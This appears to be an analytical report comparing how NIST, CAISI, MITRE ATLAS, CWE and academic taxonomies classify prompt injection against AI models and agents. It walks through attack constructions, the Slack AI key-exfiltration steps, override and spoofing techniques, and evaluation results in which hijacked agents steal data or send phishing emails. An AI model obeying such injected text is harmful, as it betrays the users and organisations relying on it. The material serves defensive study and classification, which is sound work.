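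The index omits .016 and .017, so a program that accepted only indexed identifiers would reject them even though the report defines them. NIST uploaded a corrected PDF on 1 April 2025, with changes to the authors' affiliations and the descriptions of figures. On 3 June it flagged an error on page x, where the index begins, for correction in a future revision, according to the report's web page (Vassilev et al.). The web page still showed no later edition in November 2026, so the March 2025 report remains the one to cite.

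### Changes from the 2023 edition

In the 2023 edition, which NIST published in January 2024, Vassilev and colleagues called the fourth objective for generative AI "abuse violations". An attacker did this by using an indirect injection to repurpose a system for their own ends. The 2025 edition replaced this category with "misuse enablement", and its index lists only direct prompting attacks under that heading.

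NIST's 2023 "abuse" category and its 2025 "misuse" category contain quite different attacks, despite their similar names. A web page that makes a chatbot send its users to a fake login page fits the 2023 definition of abuse, but the 2025 edition gives much the same attack as an example of an integrity violation. The standard case of misuse in 2025 is a user jailbreaking a model to obtain dangerous instructions, which involves no indirect injection. An organisation would therefore have to reread its old "abuse" cases to reclassify them, because renaming them all "misuse" would mislabel many and create a false trend.

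Vassilev's presentation lists agents among the updates to the generative AI part. The 2025 report has a short section on them, which explains that tools let a hijacked agent run code or send out data. The report has no separate class or identifier for agents and applies the existing labels whether the model answers questions or operates a computer. An analyst can therefore compare a chatbot attack with an agent attack, but the label doesn't show how much the agent could do.

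### Uneven coverage of wording

NIST's scheme is fairly good at separating the entry point from the objective. It is much weaker on construction.

The section on direct attacks has the most detailed list of techniques, which focuses on misuse. Vassilev and colleagues note that similar techniques apply to indirect attacks, and they add several that suit planted text, such as encoded commands and an initial instruction that sends the model to a second source. Role-play, encoding and refusal suppression have no identifiers. Two emails could both receive the identifiers .015 and .039 even if one gives a blunt order and the other imitates office routine, as EchoLeak did. No category covers text that imitates the formatting of a system message.

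This is a reasonable choice for a report meant to standardize broad terms, and NIST describes its taxonomy as a starting point rather than an exhaustive list. But a team that wants to know which wordings its filter misses would have to add its own labels.

The division between direct and indirect attacks is more useful to such a team. The defences NIST describes for direct attacks include monitoring users and banning those who seem malicious, but in an indirect attack that could mean banning the victim. The defences for indirect attacks include filtering instructions out of third-party data and using several models, with fewer permissions for the one that reads untrusted material. Since no current defence is complete, NIST also discusses designing systems on the assumption that injections can succeed, much as OWASP advises.

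### Agent hijacking tests in January 2025

NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), formerly the US AI Safety Institute, tests how easily attackers can hijack agents. It groups results by what the agent does, which is more specific than grouping them by the taxonomy's objectives.

CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, published in January 2025, describes tests on the upgraded October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The tests used AgentDojo, a testing framework from ETH Zurich with simulated workplace, travel, Slack and banking environments. In each scenario, a user gives the agent a legitimate task, and the agent encounters data containing instructions for a malicious task. The attack succeeds if the agent completes the malicious task.

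CAISI fixed bugs in the framework and added three kinds of malicious task: running a program from an untrusted address, sending out large amounts of user data, and sending personalised phishing emails to people the user was due to meet. CAISI frequently got the agent to carry out tasks of all three kinds.

The staff then worked with the UK AI Security Institute to write new attacks for this model. They developed the attacks on some of the workplace tasks and tested them on others. The strongest existing attack had succeeded 11% of the time, and the strongest new one 81%. The new attacks also worked in the other three environments. The gap is good evidence that a model can resist familiar attacks and still be easy to hijack, although the model is now two years old, so the success rates are a poor guide to current agents.

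CAISI looked more closely at five malicious tasks. The attacks tried to make the agent send a harmless email to a stranger, run a malicious script, send a two-factor authentication code, send phishing emails, or steal and delete the user's five largest files and demand a ransom. On average, the attacks succeeded 57% of the time. The script task was dangerous and often succeeded, while the file theft succeeded less often but would do a great deal of harm.

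NIST's taxonomy would only partly separate these tasks. The harmless email, the script and the phishing emails are all integrity violations because the agent does the attacker's task. The authentication code is a privacy compromise. The ransom task combines privacy and integrity. The user also loses access to the files, but NIST defines availability as access to the AI system itself. A company deciding what to fix first would learn more from CAISI's descriptions than from NIST's labels.

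CAISI also repeated each attack 25 times, and the average success rate rose to 80%. If every attack had an independent 57% chance of success on each attempt, nearly all would have succeeded at least once, since 1 − 0.43²⁵ is more than 0.999. The rise was much smaller, so the agent must have resisted some attacks almost every time while others succeeded easily. An average doesn't show this difference, which is another reason to report each task's results separately.

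### The 2026 competition

CAISI's more recent work draws on a public competition run by the security company Gray Swan. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports results for 13 models in 41 scenarios: 18 with tool-calling agents, 15 with coding agents and eight with agents that operate a computer through its screen. Three of the co-authors work at CAISI, and one of them, Maia Hamin, also co-wrote the NIST taxonomy.

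Each scenario had one place where the attacker could insert text and one harmful action for the attacker to trigger. In one, a user asks an assistant to check for urgent emails, and a marketing email contains instructions to mark a message about a critical deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. In most scenarios, a program checked whether the agent had taken the harmful action. A second judge usually scored the agent's final reply, which had to conceal both the injection and the action.

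The 464 participants made 271,588 attempts, of which 8,648 (about 3%) succeeded. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and attackers hijacked every model at least once. According to CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, attacks that worked on the more robust models were particularly likely to work on weaker ones too, but the reverse was not true.

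The 81% that CAISI measured in 2025 was for the strongest attack on one model, while the competition's rates include every failed experiment by every participant, so the lower rates don't mean that agents became far safer. Participants submitted only 67,634 attacks for judging, and about 13% of those succeeded. An attempt that worked but that nobody submitted would count as a failure.

Dziemian and colleagues call their results an upper bound on agents' vulnerability to single-turn attacks, because participants could see the conversation and knew exactly which action to cause. Real attackers rarely know that much. But the success rates are not an upper bound for a skilled attacker, who could do considerably better than the average participant.

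Gray Swan has since repeated the competition several times, most recently in August 2026, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). The report lists four kinds of harmful action: data theft, data destruction, system compromise and unintended payments. It calls the US partner the "Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence", apparently a new name for CAISI.

### Injection and other agent failures

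In January 2026, CAISI asked the public for information about securing agents and separated three sources of risk. An agent can encounter adversarial data, as in an indirect injection. Its model can be insecure from the start, for instance because someone poisoned the training data. Or the agent can take harmful actions without any adversarial input, for example by pursuing a goal its developers didn't intend. NIST's taxonomy covers only the first two.

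A later government document apparently distinguishes injection from an agent's own misbehaviour more sharply. According to an opinion article by Parnes (2026), *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, NIST and two other US agencies issued guidance in October 2026 that treats an action caused by an injection as one the agent was instructed to take, and therefore not as a "control incident". If Parnes is right, an organisation that counted only control incidents would miss every hijacking by prompt injection, including those in which the agent did something its user never wanted.

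## How does MITRE ATLAS divide prompt injection?

ATLAS, MITRE's knowledge base of adversary behaviour, divides an attack into steps with separate entries, whereas a NIST label describes the attack as a whole. Prompt injection is one of these steps, and other entries cover how the attacker writes the text, gets it into the system and takes data out.

### Purposes and methods

MITRE publishes ATLAS as a matrix. Each column covers one tactic, or attacker's goal, such as Initial Access or Exfiltration (the theft of data), and lists the techniques for achieving it. Some techniques have narrower versions called sub-techniques.

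Release 2026.07 of MITRE ATLAS (2026) has 16 tactics. Fourteen correspond to tactics in ATT&CK, MITRE's older matrix. The other two are AI Model Access and AI Attack Staging. In AI Attack Staging, an adversary tailors an attack to the target, for example by poisoning its model.

A technique can serve more than one purpose. LLM Jailbreak (AML.T0054), for example, appears under both Defense Evasion and Privilege Escalation. A jailbreak evades the model's guardrails when the attacker wants forbidden text, and it gains the attacker privileges when the goal is to have an agent use its tools on their behalf.

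To record an incident, an analyst lists the techniques in the order the attacker used them, with the tactic each one served. Like McHugh's kill chain, ATLAS follows an attack through stages, but an attacker can skip tactics or use them in a different order from the matrix.

Damianakis and Psounis find that OWASP, NIST and ATLAS share little beyond the distinction between direct and indirect injection. In ATLAS, both types fall under a single technique.

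### Direct, Indirect and Triggered

ATLAS lists prompt injection as the technique LLM Prompt Injection (AML.T0051). MITRE D3FEND's *LLM Prompt Injection* has a slightly older wording of the entry, in which an adversary crafts malicious prompts that cause a model to act in unintended ways. Because this definition requires an adversary, it excludes the unintentional injections that OWASP includes, as NIST's taxonomy also does.

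ATLAS places AML.T0051 under one tactic, Execution. The fit is slightly awkward because ATLAS defines Execution as running malicious code, and an injection that makes a shop's chatbot recommend a competitor runs no code in the ordinary sense. The choice makes more sense if the injected text is seen as a program that the model runs.

MITRE ATLAS divides the technique into three sub-techniques:

- Direct (AML.T0051.000): the adversary enters the prompt as a user of the model.
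- Indirect (AML.T0051.001): the prompt arrives through a separate data channel, such as a website or database.
- Triggered (AML.T0051.002): a user's action or an event in the victim's environment sets off the injection.

The first two date from October 2023. MITRE added Triggered in November 2025 and applies it only to agents.

Suppose a company's agent processes every new support ticket. An attacker submits a ticket with hidden instructions, and its arrival starts the agent. With an ordinary chatbot, somebody would have to ask a question before the model read the ticket. ATLAS calls events such as incoming emails and newly added documents "activation triggers", and has a separate entry, AML.T0084.002, for finding out which ones start a particular agent.

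Direct and Indirect describe who supplies the text and through which channel, while Triggered describes when the text takes effect. The malicious ticket is therefore both Indirect and Triggered, and an analyst can't tell from the definitions which to choose.

Read literally, Triggered covers even more, because MITRE's definition explicitly includes user actions. EchoLeak worked when an employee asked Copilot a question, and almost any indirect injection against an assistant also depends on a user action. The category would be more useful if it covered only agents that start work without anyone asking, because a team could protect such an agent by changing what starts it or by requiring approval before it acts on an outside message. Recording the trigger in a separate field would avoid the problem by letting an analyst mark any injection as direct or indirect and also note what set it off.

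Delay Execution of LLM Instructions (AML.T0094) also involves timing, with the attacker writing a prompt that states when the model should act. Some agents can't use certain tools in a turn when they have read untrusted data. An instruction that waits for the user's next message can get around this control, so ATLAS lists the technique under Defense Evasion.

### The steps around the injection

ATLAS spreads the rest of an attack over many entries. These are the ones most closely related to prompt injection in release 2026.07:

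| Technique | Identifier | Tactic | What the attacker does |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLM Prompt Crafting | AML.T0065 | Resource Development | Writes a prompt to get past the target's defences, often through repeated trials |
| LLM Prompt Obfuscation | AML.T0068 | Defense Evasion | Hides the prompt from people or filters |
| Prompt Infiltration via Public-Facing Application | AML.T0093 | Initial Access, Persistence | Places the prompt in an email, shared document or ticket for an AI system to read later |
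| LLM Prompt Injection | AML.T0051 | Execution | Gets the model to act on the prompt |
| LLM Jailbreak | AML.T0054 | Defense Evasion, Privilege Escalation | Gets around the model's safety training or guardrails |
| Extract LLM System Prompt | AML.T0056 | Exfiltration | Obtains the developer's instructions |
| LLM Prompt Self-Replication | AML.T0061 | Persistence | Makes the model copy the prompt into its output, where other models may read it |
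| LLM Response Rendering | AML.T0077 | Exfiltration | Sends data out when the user's software displays the reply |
| Exfiltration via AI Agent Tool Invocation | AML.T0086 | Exfiltration | Sends data out through an agent's tools |

Obfuscation (AML.T0068) covers two different tricks. White text on a white page hides a prompt from people, but a filter that reads the page's code can still detect it. Encoding a prompt, in base64 for example, may get it past a filter, although a person would notice something odd. A team that logs only AML.T0068 can't tell which of its safeguards failed.

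MITRE ATLAS lists jailbreaking as a separate technique, while OWASP treats it as a type of direct injection. ATLAS also counts removing a model's safeguards by changing its weights as a jailbreak, which requires no prompt. The entry describes nine common ways to write a jailbreak, including role-play and requests disguised as fiction, but ATLAS does not give them their own identifiers.

ATLAS classifies obtaining the system prompt under two tactics, depending on the attacker's purpose. Stealing the prompt as valuable intellectual property is AML.T0056, under Exfiltration, while reading it to learn how the system works is AML.T0069.002, under Discovery. The attacker might send the model the same message in both cases, so an analyst has to infer the purpose from what happened next.

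ATLAS also classifies how stolen data leaves the system, which none of the six axes covers. EchoLeak sent data out through an automatically loaded image, which matches the ATLAS technique LLM Response Rendering. In Shadowleak, ChatGPT's research agent made the outgoing request itself, which is closer to exfiltration through a tool.

Agents make the entry point harder to classify, and on 31 July MITRE revised several entries to separate cases that look alike. If an agent's tool works as intended but fetches a poisoned record from a company database, the technique is AI Agent Tool Data Poisoning (AML.T0099). If the attacker got the record into the database through a public-facing application, AML.T0093 may apply as well. Text on the attacker's own website may instead count as Drive-by Compromise (AML.T0078), and text that a malicious tool is built to return is AI Agent Tool Poisoning (AML.T0110).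 OWASP and NIST would call all of these injections indirect.

A poisoned tool can also work without prompt injection. ATLAS gives the example of an email tool that sends the user's message as requested but secretly adds the attacker as a recipient. Ordinary program code adds the recipient, so the model doesn't have to follow any malicious instruction.

### The Slack AI case

ATLAS includes case studies that apply its techniques to real incidents and demonstrations. One of them, AML.CS0035, describes an attack on Slack AI, an assistant that searches a company's Slack messages and answers questions about them. An attacker who could post in a public channel could steal data from private channels without belonging to them. The security company PromptArmor found the flaw and first disclosed it in *Data Exfiltration from Slack AI via Indirect Prompt Injection*.

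*Data Exfiltration from Slack AI via indirect prompt injection* (Willison, 2024) describes an attack designed to steal a secret API key, a credential that lets one program use another. The user has access to the key because somebody shared it in a private channel. The attacker wants Slack AI to put the key into a link. Clicking the link sends the key to the attacker's server as part of the web address.

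The ATLAS record, which PromptRiskDB reproduces, files the main steps under three tactics:

1. Resource Development: the researcher writes bait text that resembles a search for the key, so that Slack AI will retrieve it.
2. Resource Development: the researcher writes a prompt that tells the model to show an error message with a link for signing in again. The link's address has a space for the key.
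3. Persistence: the researcher creates a public channel and posts the bait and the prompt in one message. Slack AI indexes public channels, so the message enters the collection it searches.
4. Execution: the victim asks Slack AI for the key. The system retrieves the malicious message, and the model follows it.

The first three steps match Retrieval Content Crafting (AML.T0066), LLM Prompt Crafting (AML.T0065) and RAG Poisoning (AML.T0070), which means planting malicious content where a retrieval system will find it. The record labels the fourth step Indirect, although Triggered, read literally, would also fit because the victim's question set off the attack.

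Persistence comes before Execution here, the reverse of their order in the matrix. The attacker had to plant the message before the model could act on it, and the message stayed in Slack afterwards. Filing this step under Persistence helps responders see that closing the victim's chat is not enough, because the message could affect the next person who searches for a key.

The end of the attack is harder to classify. RAG Credential Harvesting (AML.T0082) covers collecting credentials from a retrieval system's documents, which fits the key well. The fake sign-in link resembles LLM Trusted Output Components Manipulation (AML.T0067), in which an attacker uses links, citations or other parts of a reply to make it look trustworthy. LLM Response Rendering fits more loosely because its main example is an image that loads without a click, and the Slack victim had to click.

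According to OECD's *Slack AI Vulnerability Exposes Private Channel Data* (2024), Slack has since fixed the flaw. The label "indirect injection" would describe only the fourth step of the attack. Listing the full sequence of techniques also shows that a company could have stopped the attack earlier, by keeping untrusted public channels out of the search, or later, by blocking links to unknown sites.

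### Maturity labels

In September 2025, MITRE began labeling each technique by the strength of the evidence for its use. In MITRE ATLAS's *Updates* (2025), "Feasible" means the technique has worked in a research or academic setting. The next level, "Demonstrated", roughly means it has been tested on realistic systems, and "Realized" means real attackers have used it.

ATLAS rates prompt injection (AML.T0051) as Realized overall. It gives the Direct sub-technique the same rating, but rates Indirect and Triggered as Demonstrated, which is a lower level. An analyst who read only the main entry would overstate the evidence in ATLAS for indirect attacks.

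The label for Indirect may be too cautious, because people are clearly planting injections on web pages. Damianakis and Psounis cite a scan of 1.2 billion web addresses that found more than 12,000 injections, and a Google measurement in which malicious injections rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. But these figures only count attempts. They don't prove that MITRE should change the label, because a planted injection may never have fooled a model.

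Other labels are hard to reconcile. MITRE ATLAS labels extracting a system prompt to steal it as Feasible, but discovering one to learn about the system as Demonstrated. If testers have obtained system prompts from realistic systems for the second purpose, the same method would presumably work for theft.

ATLAS gives exfiltration through agent tools a maturity rating of Realized. The entry covers both injections that misuse a legitimate tool and tools that are malicious from the start, so the rating doesn't show that real attackers have used prompt injection to steal data this way. Maturity also measures evidence of use, not how often an attack succeeds, so it isn't a ranking of risk.

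### From techniques to defences

ATLAS keeps mitigations in a separate list and links each one to the techniques it may help against. The September 2025 release had 26 mitigations. PromptRiskDB shows AI Telemetry Logging (AML.M0024) among those linked to AML.T0051. Logging can help a team detect an injection or work out what happened, but it doesn't stop the model from following the injected instructions.

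Copies of ATLAS data can omit tactics. PromptRiskDB's *Indirect* lists two mitigations but no tactics for that sub-technique, while MITRE's own file links it to Execution. A company that builds a dashboard from such a copy could lose the tactics that make ATLAS useful.

D3FEND, MITRE's catalogue of defensive techniques, infers links between attacks and defences from the digital artifacts both involve, such as files and network traffic. Its pages for prompt injection (AML.T0051) and the sub-technique *Triggered* list no artifacts, though both invite readers to contribute some. Until someone does, defenders can't use D3FEND to find countermeasures to prompt injection.

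MITRE has made more progress on testing. Its *Secure AI v2 Release* (2026) describes scripts that imitate attacks on AI systems. The first scenarios include prompt injection against organisations' chatbots, and testers can choose which model to attack. MITRE plans to release the code and connect it to Caldera, its software for rehearsing attacks.

### CWE-1427 and the flaw in the software

MITRE also classifies prompt injection in CWE, its catalogue of software weaknesses. *CWE-1427*, "Improper Neutralization of Input Used for LLM Prompting", describes a product that builds prompts from outside data in a way that makes the model fail to distinguish the user's input from the developer's directions. A CWE weakness is a flaw in the product that exists before any attack, whereas an ATLAS technique is an action an adversary takes.

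The entry lists "prompt injection" as an alternative name but describes it as an "attack-oriented term" that can also involve other weaknesses. Max Rattray of the security company Praetorian submitted the weakness in June 2024, and MITRE published it that November. It is a subtype of CWE-77, command injection. Preamble also originally called the attack "command injection".

One of MITRE's examples is a program that explains the difference between two CWE entries. The user supplies two identifiers, and the program inserts them into a prompt. An attacker adds a request for a pirate poem after the second identifier, and the model writes the poem along with its explanation. MITRE suggests rejecting any input that doesn't have the exact format of an identifier.

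This works because the legitimate input is predictable. But an email assistant has to accept ordinary sentences, and a malicious instruction can consist entirely of those. MITRE nevertheless rates sanitising user input as highly effective, and clearly separating input from instructions as moderately effective. The first rating seems too high for free text, since Microsoft's classifiers did not detect an attack in the EchoLeak email.

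The entry is also unclear about indirect injection. Its description warns that external sources, including documents from a retrieval system, may be malicious. But it also tells people who classify vulnerabilities that a different weakness, which it doesn't name, may be the root cause if the product used third-party sources it shouldn't have trusted, or if the problem is jailbreaking. For Slack AI, an analyst could justify CWE-1427 because the model treated a message as an instruction, or another weakness because the search trusted a public channel.

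CWE can also describe a sequence of flaws. In one real example from the CWE-1427 entry, a software library uses a language model to write database queries and chart the results. CWE-1427 lets an attacker alter the prompt, and a second weakness, CWE-94, lets the altered output run as arbitrary Python code. The developers could break the chain by fixing either flaw. ATLAS would describe the same incident through the attacker's actions, but MITRE D3FEND's *Improper Neutralization of Input Used for LLM Prompting* doesn't link CWE-1427 to any attack technique, so the analyst has to make the connection.

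GCVE's *Improper Neutralization of Input Used for LLM Prompting* lists only 19 vulnerability records under the entry so far. The newest, from 3 August 2026, describes a flaw in Amazon's Strands Agents Tools that could let an injection bypass the consent check on a tool that runs shell commands. The number of known prompt injection flaws is probably much higher, since MITRE advises classifying some indirect injections and jailbreaks under other weaknesses.

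## How do researchers classify the wording of an injection?

ATLAS has an entry for writing a malicious prompt, but few of the techniques for doing so have their own identifiers. Academic researchers have been classifying these techniques since 2022. Most of the early schemes collect wordings that had already worked on some model. PIAtlas, published in October 2026, instead starts from how a model handles an instruction and examines where an attacker could interfere.

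### Goal hijacking and prompt leaking

Perez and Ribeiro (2022), in *Ignore Previous Prompt*, studied two attacks on GPT-3. In goal hijacking, a user makes the model print a chosen phrase instead of doing its task. The other attack, prompt leaking, is what NIST calls prompt extraction. Both names describe goals, and *Survey of Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models Revealed by Adversarial Attacks* (2023) lists them as attackers' objectives.

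Perez and Ribeiro's PromptInject framework assembles attacks from interchangeable parts. One part is a command to ignore the model's instructions, another is a row of characters that separates the attack from the text before it, and another is the phrase the attacker wants the model to print. Perez and Ribeiro tested these attacks on 35 prompts from OpenAI's examples page.

Wording made a large difference. An order to print the hidden instructions succeeded 2.9% of the time, while an order to spell-check them, which had the same goal, succeeded 23.6% of the time. In goal hijacking, a ten-character separator raised the success rate from 43.6% to 58.6%. The models date from 2022 or earlier, so these rates don't indicate how current models would perform, but the differences are a good reason to record an injection's construction separately from its goal.

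Perez and Ribeiro wrote the parts by hand, and one attack can combine several of them. They considered only malicious users, which leaves out indirect injection, and they had no category for encoded text, persuasion or role-play.

### HouYi's three components

HouYi, an automated attack introduced in *Prompt Injection attack against LLM-integrated Applications* (2023), also builds an injection from parts:

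- The framework looks like ordinary input to the application.
- The separator breaks the connection between the developer's prompt and the text that follows.
- The disruptor contains the attacker's request.

According to McHugh, HouYi's developers modelled these parts on those of an SQL injection. HouYi needs access to the application and its documentation, but no knowledge of its internal workings. A language model analyses the application and writes the three parts. Another model, such as GPT-3.5, then judges whether the attack worked. If it didn't, HouYi revises the separator and disruptor.

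Every HouYi attack has all three components, so their presence doesn't distinguish one attack from another. An analyst can still compare attacks component by component, for example to find two injections with the same request but different separators. The separator is a broad category, though. It includes both a change of language and a sentence that treats the earlier task as finished, and a filter that detects one could easily miss the other. The disruptor mostly shows the attacker's goal.

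McHugh interprets HouYi as showing that successful injections against real applications need all three components. EchoLeak is probably a counterexample, because its email disguised the instructions as office guidance, with no obvious break between the guidance and the instructions.

### An attack as a function

Liu, Jia and colleagues (2023), in *Formalizing and Benchmarking Prompt Injection Attacks and Defenses*, give the idea of composable parts a mathematical form. An application has a target task, made up of an instruction *s*ᵗ and data *x*ᵗ. The attacker wants the model to do an injected task instead, with its own instruction *s*ᵉ and data *x*ᵉ. An attack 𝒜 turns the target data into compromised data:

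*x̃* = 𝒜(*x*ᵗ, *s*ᵉ, *x*ᵉ)

The application then sends the model *s*ᵗ ⊕ *x̃*, where ⊕ joins two pieces of text. Suppose an employer asks a model whether an applicant has three years' experience with a programming tool. The employer's question is *s*ᵗ and the résumé is *x*ᵗ. The applicant wants the model to print the word "yes", so *s*ᵉ is the instruction to print and *x*ᵉ is "yes".

Liu and colleagues took four attacks from earlier papers and blog posts, expressed each one in this notation, and combined them into a fifth.

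| Attack | Compromised data *x̃* | What the attacker adds to the injected task | Average score on GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | *x*ᵗ ⊕ *s*ᵉ ⊕ *x*ᵉ | Nothing | 0.62 |
| Escape characters | *x*ᵗ ⊕ *c* ⊕ *s*ᵉ ⊕ *x*ᵉ | A special character *c*, such as a line break | 0.66 |
| Context ignoring | *x*ᵗ ⊕ *i* ⊕ *s*ᵉ ⊕ *x*ᵉ | Text *i* that tells the model to ignore its earlier instructions | 0.65 |
| Fake completion | *x*ᵗ ⊕ *r* ⊕ *s*ᵉ ⊕ *x*ᵉ | A false response *r* to the target task | 0.70 |
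| Combined | *x*ᵗ ⊕ *c* ⊕ *r* ⊕ *c* ⊕ *i* ⊕ *s*ᵉ ⊕ *x*ᵉ | All three | Higher than the other four |

The score measures how well the model did the injected task, averaged over 49 pairings of seven ordinary language tasks, such as spam detection and summarising. The naive attack, which uses no trick, scored 0.62, so most of the success came from putting a second task in the data. The ranking of the middle attacks depends on the model, since context ignoring scored slightly higher than escape characters on Google's PaLM 2.

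The attacks in the table combine three optional ingredients, *c*, *i* and *r*. Ignoring order and repetition, there are eight possible combinations, including none. Liu and colleagues tested five but skipped the three pairs, so their results can't show whether the combined attack needs all three ingredients.

Because 𝒜 can be any function, the formula covers many more attacks than the five on the list, including encoded instructions and role-play. An analyst using the list would probably have to call EchoLeak "naive", since its email had no special separator, false response or order to ignore anything. That label wouldn't describe the wording that got the email past Microsoft's classifiers.

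The definition also excludes attacks that a user types into a chatbot, because it assumes the attacker can change the data but not the instruction. It further requires the model to do the injected task *instead of* the target task. An agent that answers the user's question and also sends a file to the attacker doesn't strictly qualify, although an attacker who wants to avoid notice would prefer that result.

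Researchers have since tested a wider range of wordings. *Rethinking Assessments of Prompt Injection Attacks* (2026) reports results from 143,745 queries with 21 attack instructions, in settings that included 37 real-world applications. The real applications were more vulnerable than those in research settings, so benchmarks with artificial tasks may understate the danger.

### Collecting known techniques

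The organisers of HackAPrompt, a prompt-hacking competition, compiled a much longer list. According to Damianakis and Psounis, it contains 29 techniques drawn from the literature and the competition, including obfuscation and ways of stopping a model from refusing. One attack can match several techniques. The list has no class for social engineering, and it predates the spread of agents.

In *An Early Categorization of Prompt Injection Attacks on Large Language Models*, Rossi, Michel and colleagues (2024) collected attacks from papers, code repositories, social media and jailbreak forums during 2023. They kept an attack only if several sources documented it well or their own tests confirmed it. They grouped the remaining 17 variants into six direct and four indirect classes.

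They distinguish the direct classes by how the attacker gets around restrictions:

- Double character: the model answers as two characters, and only one of them follows the rules.
- Virtualization: the model enters an imaginary unrestricted mode or machine.
- Obfuscation: the attacker encodes or otherwise disguises the request.
- Payload splitting: the attacker sends harmless-looking pieces and asks the model to join them.
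- Adversarial suffix: a computer search produces a meaningless string that makes the model comply.
- Instruction manipulation: the attacker tells the model to reveal or ignore its instructions.

These are mostly ways of writing, although "adversarial suffix" also records how the attacker found the text, and "instruction manipulation" includes a goal.

Rossi and colleagues classify indirect injections by the attacker's route instead. An attacker sends an active injection straight to a target, for example by email, but places a passive one on a public page. In a user-driven injection, the attacker persuades someone to paste a malicious prompt into a model, which is hard to classify under OWASP's definitions. In a virtual injection, the attacker alters the examples used to train the model, which NIST would treat as data poisoning.

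As a result, the scheme records whether a chat message is encoded, but not whether an email is. An encoded email would be classed as an active injection, just like one in plain English. Rossi and colleagues describe the direct classes as distinct methods and have no rule for attacks that combine them, though an attacker could easily put an encoded request inside a role-play.

### How PIAtlas derives six classes

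Damianakis and Psounis hold the attacker's request fixed and ask what else in the injected text the attacker could change to make the model comply. In their running example, the attacker wants an email assistant to send meeting notes to an outside address.

Researchers describe a model's handling of an instruction as six decisions, each based on a different part of the text. An attacker can change one part without changing the request, and each part defines a class of wording.

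| Class | The model's decision | What the attacker changes | Some techniques |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction manipulation (F1) | Whether the text is an instruction, and how it ranks against others | The instruction itself | Plain commands, overrides, indirect phrasing |
| Structural spoofing (F2) | Where the text came from | The apparent source | Fake system tags, invented conversation turns, counterfeit tool results |
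| Obfuscation (F3) | How to read the text | Its legibility to inspection | Encoding, translation, splitting |
| Social engineering (F4) | Whether the reasons for complying are good enough | The reason to comply | Claims of authority, urgency, emotional appeals |
| Scenario framing (F5) | Whether the request suits the situation | The situation | Personas, fiction, simulations |
| Output coercion (F6) | What form the response should take | The form of the response | Dictated openings, bans on refusing, forced formats |

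The six decisions are a simplified description of how models behave. Damianakis and Psounis don't claim that a network contains six corresponding parts. They based the description on how developers train models, how models imitate human writing, and which attacks people have documented. Known attacks therefore influenced the derivation, although it didn't begin with a list of them.

Each class divides into techniques by one criterion, such as the trusted element a spoof imitates or the kind of persuasion social engineering uses. A technique must be visible in the text and must affect the model rather than a human reader or a detector. It can't alter the request or duplicate another technique in its class. The 34 techniques divide further into 131 sub-techniques.

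### One request in six forms

Suppose someone emails an office worker whose AI assistant can edit the calendar. The sender wants the assistant to add a reminder to water the plants. The sender could write this harmless request in six ways:

- **Instruction manipulation:** The email orders the assistant to add the reminder, or tells it to drop the user's task first. This relies on the model's training to follow instructions.
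- **Structural spoofing:** The sender puts the order in formatting that imitates a system message. Models learn in training to give text in that format more authority.
- **Obfuscation:** The sender encodes the order in base64 or writes it in a less common language. A filter built for plain English may miss it, although the model can still read it.
- **Social engineering:** The sender claims to be the office manager and warns that the plants will die by Friday. Models learn from human writing, in which people often comply for such reasons.
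- **Scenario framing:** The email casts the assistant as a gardener in a game, where setting reminders is part of the role. The request now seems normal for the situation.
- **Output coercion:** The email requires the reply to open by confirming the reminder and forbids the assistant to ask the user first. A model that has started to agree tends to continue.

The request and the entry point are the same each time. Attackers can also combine the methods, for example by putting a base64-encoded instruction inside a fake system message, which uses both obfuscation and structural spoofing.

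### Boundary rules

Each class has a test that an annotator can apply to the text without guessing the attacker's intent. The annotator first decodes any hidden text, because the other tests depend on what it contains. The annotator then tests for structural spoofing, output coercion, scenario framing, social engineering and instruction manipulation, in that order.

If two definitions seem to fit the same words, the annotator asks which part of the text those words change. Damianakis and Psounis apply this to a number of similar cases, including these:

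| What the text contains | One form | A similar form |
|---|---|---|
| A claim of authority | In a fake tag: structural spoofing | In ordinary prose: social engineering |
| A role | Assigned to the model: scenario framing | Claimed by a person: social engineering |
| Words for the assistant | Presented as something it already said: structural spoofing | Dictated for its next reply: output coercion |
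| Pressure not to refuse | An argument: social engineering | A ban: output coercion |
| A foreign language | The instruction is written in it: obfuscation | The model is asked to translate: instruction manipulation |
| Emphasis | "Important": instruction manipulation | A real-world deadline: social engineering |

Obfuscation is the only class that can apply to the same words as another class, because it changes how those words are written. White text on a white page doesn't change what the model receives, so PIAtlas classifies it as a delivery method. Invisible characters that reach the model count as obfuscation. PIAtlas therefore separates white text from encoding, while ATLAS groups them together.

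The rule for instruction manipulation is less useful because nearly every injection meets it. A text normally qualifies for a class by departing from the plain form of the request, which is a bare command, but a bare command already qualifies as instruction manipulation. Analysts therefore need the techniques below this class, such as "plain command" and "override", to distinguish one injection from another.

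### Are six classes enough?

Damianakis and Psounis call the number six a heuristic and give three reasons for it. The six parts seem to cover everything an attacker can change about the wording of known attacks. Each part can change while the others stay the same. Six is also a convenient level of detail, because finer divisions describe how a part changes and broader ones combine things that attackers vary separately.

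They would add a class only if a candidate met all four of these conditions:

1. It works through a mechanism that no existing class covers.
2. It can't become a technique of an existing class without changing how it works.
3. It appears in at least three independent public sources or disclosed incidents.
4. It has a type of defence distinct from those for the other classes.

They would merge two classes if models turned out to process both parts in a single decision, or if one class could include all the other's techniques without changing how those techniques work.

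Several attacks that seem new fit the existing classes. Crescendo, a jailbreak that builds up over several messages, is social engineering because the attacker relies on earlier commitments. Many-shot attacks are structural spoofing because they fill the context with invented exchanges. A meaningless string found by computer search is usually obfuscation, since the search is only how the attacker found it.

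PIAtlas excludes some other cases. It labels each message in a multi-turn attack separately and ignores their order, and it leaves out altered images that contain no readable instruction. These exclusions are reasonable for a taxonomy of text, but they make a six-class scheme easier to justify. Crescendo, a multi-turn attack, works partly because each message builds on the one before, so calling the sequence "delivery" leaves out much of what makes the attack effective.

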